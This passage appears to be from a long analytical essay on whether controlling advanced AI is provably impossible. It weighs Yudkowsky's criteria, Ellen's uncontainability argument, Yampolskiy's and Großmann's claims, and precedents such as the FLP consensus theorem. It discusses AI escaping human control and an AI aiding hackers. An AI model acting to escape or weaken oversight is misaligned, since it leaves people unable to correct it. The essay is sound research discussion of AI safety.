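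Ellen's argument is about effects as well as goals, so goal preservation is not a complete answer to it. An institution could keep the goal of protecting people for a million years and still poison them by accident. With that goal intact, though, it would have every reason to look for such accidents and to act when people began to fall ill. Goal preservation therefore removes one of the main ways control could fail.

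*AGI and Lock-in* also makes two large assumptions: that people learn how to give an AGI the goals they intend, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. The institution would then be strong enough to stop rivals with other values from growing, so competition could no longer favour them. That would also keep selection among factories from removing their inspectors. Selection would be much harder to resist in a world of many competing companies and states.

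Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate the internal causes of drift, but say that they can't identify and exclude every possible cause. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could survive without any progress.

Such a civilisation would also avoid much of the problem in steps 2 and 3 of Petillo's summary. If its factories used the same designs for centuries, they would produce few new kinds of side effect, and people and machines would have a long time to discover the old ones. Ellen could reply that machines built to a fixed design still wear out, that replacements are never perfect, and that the surroundings keep changing. But inspectors would mostly be looking for departures from a known design, which is the kind of error that checksums, spare copies and repairs handle best.

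## What a proof of categorical impossibility would need

The theorems covered so far apply to every mind only under assumptions that advanced AI may not meet, so they fall short of a full proof of uncontrollability. Yudkowsky made an early attempt in 2006 to work out what such a proof would have to contain.

### Yudkowsky's criteria

Yudkowsky's criteria, which *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* also quotes, require a proof of one of two statements. The first is that an AI can't keep its decision system knowably stable through many modifications at a low total risk. The second is that nobody can knowably tie the AI's decisions to what its programmers wanted while the AI's model of the world changes.

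The first statement is about keeping a goal, and the second is about what the goal refers to. Suppose programmers want an AI to make diamonds. Its model of the world may at first describe diamonds as hard, clear stones, and later as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. The goal has to carry over from one description to the next.

Showing that every modification carries some risk would not prove the first statement, because the total risk could still stay low. If the risk were the same each time, a total of 1 percent over a billion modifications would require a risk of about one in 100 billion for each. The total could also stay that low if the risk fell fast enough from one modification to the next. An impossibility proof would have to rule out both patterns.

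When Yampolskiy quotes the same passage, he adds in brackets that it concerns a proof about "a stable goal system", which is a narrower subject than control. An AI with drifting goals might stay harmless behind a filter that it can't change, and one with a stable and benevolent goal might still poison people by accident. Ellen made the second point to a commenter who hoped to define goals that would survive any change in the AI's model, replying that even then the AI could model only a tiny portion of its side effects. So proving either statement would not be enough to show that AI is uncontrollable, and someone might show that it is without proving either.

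### Two grades of claim

Ellen distinguishes two claims about AGI. The weaker, *uncontainability*, is that there is no way to establish a sound statistical guarantee that the long-term risk of human extinction stays below some reasonable limit. The stronger, *convergence*, is that human extinction becomes certain in the long run and that this trend could not be otherwise.

Let P(c, m, T) be the probability that an AI m, under a controller c, causes human extinction within T years. Convergence means that P(c, m, T) tends to 1 as T grows, for every c and m. Uncontainability means that nobody could ever show, for any c and m, that P(c, m, T) stays below the limit.

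If convergence is true, uncontainability over a long enough period is also true, because no sound method can show that a limit holds when it doesn't. The reverse doesn't follow, because an AI could be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Suppose a sealed box contains either a bomb or a stone, and nobody can ever examine it. Nobody can show that the box is safe, even if it contains only a stone.

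Proving convergence also wouldn't show how soon extinction is likely. Any constant yearly risk, however small, becomes a certainty over unlimited time, whether it comes from asteroids or AI. To show that AGI would probably kill everyone within 500 years, Ellen would need to know how fast the probability rises.

### The requirements

A full proof would therefore have to show that, for a stated probability p and time T, P(c, m, T) is greater than p for every controller c and every AI m of a defined kind.

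A proof must start with definitions. Ellen proposes to define control, general AI and staying safe, state the rules that such a physical system must obey, and then derive a contradiction. The essay supplies the definitions but leaves out the formal reasoning for brevity. A small change in a definition can change the result. In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) treats the problem as how humans could control an AI "arbitrarily". Humans who couldn't do that might still be able to stop the AI from killing them.

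The proof must also cover every controller, including methods nobody has thought of yet and safeguards as simple as a fence, so finding a flaw in each known method is not enough. The theorem behind Alfonseca and colleagues' containment argument does cover every program checker, but it applies only when the checker must judge arbitrary programs.

A proof of categorical impossibility needs at least one premise that is true of the actual world but false of the toy worlds in which control succeeds. It is not enough that parts keep failing, that a pressure never stops, and that a system controls only a small share of its effects, because these are also true of some of those toy worlds.

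Next, the proof must measure the control that safety needs and the control that is available in the same units. The data-rate theorem compares the bits per step that a controller receives with the bits per step needed to contain growing errors. Ellen argues that losses multiply over the five steps of a control loop. If each step handles 90 percent of the effects that reach it, only about 59 percent are still under control at the end. If the same effects defeat every step, however, the figure stays at 90 percent. In either case, a share of effects can't be compared with what survival requires until someone works out which effects matter and how strongly. Step 5 of Petillo's summary states that safety needs more control than any system can have, but it doesn't measure the two in the same units.

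The values of p and T matter because an unavoidable risk may be too low to worry about. Suppose somebody proved that no controller can reduce the yearly risk below one in ten million. Absolute safety would then be impossible, but the risk over 1,000 years could still be as low as 0.01 percent, a hundredth of what a 1 percent target would allow.

An argument also fails if it would show that people can't control things they already control. Yampolskiy quotes such a "theorem", though he remarks that the claims he collected from other people lack rigour. In it, someone extracts the code of an AI that has been proved safe, removes the safety features and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. The conclusion is that the global control problem has no solution. By the same reasoning, nobody could make road traffic safe, because anyone can take a safe car and remove its brakes.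 The danger is real, and proving one program safe doesn't prevent it. But whether someone would do this, and whether others could stop them, depends on people and institutions, and the argument has no premises about either.

Finally, the conclusion must still hold when control only has to be good enough, not perfect. Impossibility proofs in other fields vary widely in this respect.

### Perpetual motion and other precedents

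In a closed mill, a waterwheel turns a millstone and also drives a pump that returns the water to the top. When 100 kilograms of water fall 2 metres, they release about 1,960 joules. Lifting them back takes at least as much, so no energy is left for grinding. Conservation of energy applies to every closed mill. Asking for less flour barely helps, because once a closed mill has used up its stored energy, it can't grind even one more sack.

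A mill can avoid the limit on perpetual motion by drawing energy from its surroundings. A river can drive it for centuries, because sunlight keeps returning water to the hills. Some clocks run for years on changes in air pressure, without anyone winding them. An inventor who accepts an outside source of energy can therefore get most of what perpetual motion seemed to offer.

The computer scientist Richard Lipton argued in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (2009) that an impossibility proof is only as strong as its assumptions about which methods are allowed. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but it becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it.

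Sometimes the assumption is harder to notice. Lipton recalled a paper from the early 1900s, whose reference he had lost, arguing that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. Its physics was correct, but it implicitly assumed that the rocket's mass stayed constant. A real rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, and it can drop its empty stages.

Proofs of safety can fail in the same way. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard designed a method for exchanging secret keys that quantum physics was supposed to make unbreakable. The proof assumed that the equipment sends photons one at a time. Some equipment occasionally sends several at once, and an eavesdropper can exploit the extra ones.

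*Impossibility theorems in AI* repeats Lipton's advice that someone who proves that no method of a certain type can solve a problem should look carefully at other types before giving up.

### Computers that can't be sure of agreeing

A theorem about computer networks is a closer parallel to AI control, because it rules out every method of a certain type. Suppose several computers must agree whether to carry out a bank transfer, and each begins by proposing yes or no. AcaWiki's *Impossibility of distributed consensus with one faulty process* lists three things a good method should guarantee: every working computer eventually decides, they all make the same decision, and at least one computer proposed that decision.

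Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic method can guarantee all three if messages may take any length of time and even one computer may crash. The difficulty is that the others can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Call a situation *open* if either decision is still possible.
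2. At least one starting situation is open. To see this, begin with every computer proposing no, and change one proposal at a time until they all propose yes. If no start were open, the decision would have to switch between two starts that differ in only one computer's proposal. But that computer may crash before it sends anything. The others then can't tell the two starts apart, so they must make the same decision in both.
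3. From any open situation, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the situation open. Otherwise there would be a point at which the order of two deliveries settled the decision. If the messages go to different computers, the order makes no difference. If they go to the same computer, it may crash, and the others must decide without knowing the order.
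4. The network can repeat step 3 forever. Every message arrives and no computer crashes, but nobody ever decides.

When the result appeared in a journal in 1985, it settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years, according to *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008). Researchers already knew that agreement was possible in networks with reliable timing.

Computers in real networks routinely reach agreement, mainly by using randomness or time limits. With randomness, undecided computers toss coins, so no fixed order of messages can keep them undecided forever. If each round has at least a 1 in 32 chance of ending the deadlock, the chance that it lasts 600 rounds is at most about five in a billion. With time limits, if one computer takes too long to respond, the others go on without it. A well-designed method with time limits never produces conflicting decisions, though it may stall while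 the network is slow.

Nancy Lynch, who co-authored the theorem, later surveyed the field in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*. Her survey also counted proofs that a task requires at least a certain amount of resources. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Impossibility proofs*, she remarked that developers often keep trying after someone has proved their aim impossible. They may accept a system that works with "sufficiently high probability", and because of the theorem they then have to state more clearly what their system does.

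Some engineers relax the demand with less justification. A commenter on Lipton's post pointed out that, in theory, a system needs at least four computers to tolerate one that fails arbitrarily. Few aircraft systems have that much redundancy, because their designers dismiss some failures as too unlikely, even though nobody can calculate the risk. If AI developers did the same, an impossibility theorem would not prove them wrong, but they would have no guarantee.

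### Five kinds of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the results in their survey by five mechanisms. They trace most of them to a mismatch in size, such as finite evidence about infinitely many cases.

| Mechanism | Source of the limit | Example | A way to relax the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite proofs can't cover every truth | Rice's theorem | Judge particular programs |
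| Indistinguishability | Different states produce the same data | Two tanks with one sensor for their total | Add a sensor |
| Induction | Many theories fit the same experience | No-free-lunch theorems | Use knowledge of what is likely |
| Trade-offs | Good things conflict | Arrow's theorem on voting | Accept less of one of them |
| Intractability | The computation costs too much | PSPACE-hard checks | Choose a design that is easy to check |

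Results about formal models are distinct from results about systems that learn from data. A theorem about a formal model applies to an actual AI only if the model accurately describes that AI.

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, by Wolpert and William Macready, show how much a learner's success can depend on whether its expectations fit the world. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of three inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for two of them. If all eight possible rules are equally likely, the third answer is as likely to be yes as no, so every learner predicts it correctly half the time on average, however intelligent it is. But the world has regularities, and a learner that expects them can do better. To prove AI uncontrollable in this way, one would have to show that its dangers follow no pattern that a controller could learn.

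The survey adds its own theorem that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. A process that was fully aware of itself would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end, which limited resources don't allow. The theorem covers all minds that meet its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the unobserved processes are dangerous. For example, people are usually not harmed by being unaware of most of what their livers do.

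Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system based on rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to combine everyone's preferences perfectly. It matters less for Ellen's question, because people who disagree about almost everything else can still agree that humanity should survive.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits of deduction, together with our ignorance of the world's basic laws, rule out 100 percent guarantees of safety. They add that probabilistic guarantees are attainable and ask how strong these need to be. So the survey's general conclusion does not rule out guarantees that are good enough.

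### Yampolskiy's general case

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He concentrates on the version he considers hardest, controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be fully controllable, so his argument doesn't apply to all existing software.

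As he says, a solution to the hardest version would also solve the easier ones. But a proof that the hardest version is unsolvable would not rule out solving the easier ones. He predicts that progress will eventually force people to face the hardest version, but they could avoid it by choosing not to build the systems that raise it.

*Limits to the controllability of AGI* summarises his main argument, which presents the trade-off between obedience and safety as a dilemma. People who control an AI may give it malicious orders, but people have no control if the AI is in charge.

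The same dilemma applies to an airliner. A pilot with full control could crash it on purpose, and a computer that overruled the pilot would take that control away. Airlines reduce the danger with a second pilot, medical checks and computers that block some dangerous manoeuvres. These measures don't give perfect control or perfect safety, but flying is very safe. An AI that obeyed most orders and refused those that would kill large numbers of people would be a similar compromise. The dilemma shows that such a compromise gives up some control and some safety, but it doesn't show that the loss is too great to accept.

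The proof based on the order "Disobey!" also applies too broadly. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that it covers any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even an agent's attempts to control itself. People do follow instructions and control themselves well enough for many purposes, so the proof must rule out something much stricter than useful control.

Yampolskiy answers that where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". A 1 percent risk of extinction is much better than a 50 percent risk, even if it is reasonable to refuse both, and a proof that nobody can reach zero doesn't show which of the two is achievable. To make his case, Yampolskiy would need to derive a minimum risk that no controller can get below, and he doesn't.

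### The case against solving alignment once and for all

The title of a November 2026 position paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, sounds like a claim of categorical impossibility. In it, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee it in general even with a fixed target, and that aligned AI could still do serious harm.

On the first point, Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. People at the time would probably have approved. If language models later caused a disaster, someone who judged by results could call the AI misaligned. Almost any accident could count as misalignment on this view, so the target has to be set in advance. Großmann doubts that human values can serve as that target, because people disagree, their values change, and AI may help to change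 them. This is a serious objection to aligning AI with human values as a whole, but it has less force against Ellen's minimal standard of safety, because the temperatures and air that people need to survive don't change with their opinions.

For the second claim, Großmann cites hardness and undecidability theorems, including those of Alfonseca and colleagues and of Yao. Großmann calls them "general worst-case results" and says they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann defends worst-case analysis because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. This reasoning is right for a method meant to certify every AI, but developers need to certify only their own systems.

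Großmann also answers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough. Rare failures add up, and they can spread when AI systems copy themselves. A system used ten billion times a day that fails once in a billion uses will fail about ten times a day. If one in a million of these failures causes an irreversible disaster, there will be one about every 270 years, which is far too often. Better safeguards against the spread of failures could make such disasters much rarer. The argument gives a good reason to demand very low failure rates, but it doesn't show that they are unattainable.

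The third claim is that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. For example, an AI could help hackers who might otherwise give up on an unfamiliar target by explaining the software, interpreting some logs and helping to adapt existing code. Each of these might be acceptable by itself, but together they might make the attack possible. Großmann also describes police software that sends more officers to an area where officers have recorded more crime. The extra officers record still more crime there, so the software sends even more officers, whether or not the area has become more dangerous.

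These examples show that checking each AI separately isn't enough, but they don't show that a system of AIs must be less safe than its parts. Von Neumann's machines, for instance, were more reliable than their parts.

Großmann recommends continuously monitoring AI's effects, restricting some uses, and having developers and institutions respond quickly when something goes wrong. Together these measures form a control loop, so the paper relies on AI being controllable to some degree. Its argument is against treating safety as a problem that people can solve once and then forget.

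### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. Yudkowsky thinks it disrespects human ingenuity to call a challenge impossible without studying it in the best available technical detail. Commenters told Ellen that a capable AI could keep its successors safe. Ellen replied that the burden of proof was on them, because they were in effect claiming that engineering could remove a risk of extinction.

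The sides in this debate are partly talking about different claims. As with step 5, builders should have to show that their system is safe enough, and anyone who says that no controller could make it safe has to support that claim. Anyone who says that safe control is possible in principle also needs an argument, such as a design that would work. If none of them succeeds, we still don't know whether safe control is possible, and the system has not been shown to be safe.

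Researchers' failure to solve the problem so far is only weak evidence that it is unsolvable. Suppose somebody starts with even odds that the problem is solvable, and thinks researchers would have had a 20 percent chance of solving it by now if it were. The failure should raise that person's probability that it is unsolvable from 50 percent to only about 56 percent. One of Ellen's commenters similarly noted that foundational problems in better-funded fields have stayed open for much longer than twenty years.

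The researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, also thinks that we can learn little from early failures unless they produce proofs of impossibility. He adds that such a proof could be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI, and people would find it easier to agree not to build one if they knew that alignment was impossible.

### What the difference would change

Suppose a law forbids anyone to build AGI without a proof that it is safe. If such proofs are difficult but possible, the law delays AGI until someone finds one. If they are impossible, the law bans AGI permanently, even if the legislators meant the ban to be temporary.

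The ban would apply whether or not AGI would be dangerous. If Ellen's uncontainability claim is true but convergence is false, some designs might be safe although nobody could ever prove it, and the ban would cover those too. Society might reasonably accept that loss. Ellen thinks uncontainability alone would be reason enough never to come close to building AGI.

If the law demanded absolute certainty of safety, no system that acts in the physical world could comply, and the ban would follow without any special theory about AI. A law that set a maximum probability of disaster over a stated period would allow developers to use evidence to show compliance, but it would still amount to a ban until someone could show that a system met the limit.

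The difference between impossible and unsolved may not matter much for deciding whether to build AGI now, as Ellen told Porter. Karl von Wendt made a similar point with an analogy. If an uncontrolled nuclear reaction would set fire to the atmosphere unless contained, nobody should start one before finding a way to contain it, whether or not such a way exists. Porter, too, thought Ellen's arguments could show that building AI is unwise.

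The difference matters more for what people do during a pause. If control is only unsolved, they have reason to keep funding research on it and to decide in advance what evidence would end the pause. If control is impossible for a particular kind of AI, money spent on making that kind safe would do more good elsewhere, for example in enforcing the ban or developing kinds of AI that the proof doesn't cover. Großmann worries about a third possibility, that people will wait for a complete solution that never arrives and neglect protections against the AI they already have.
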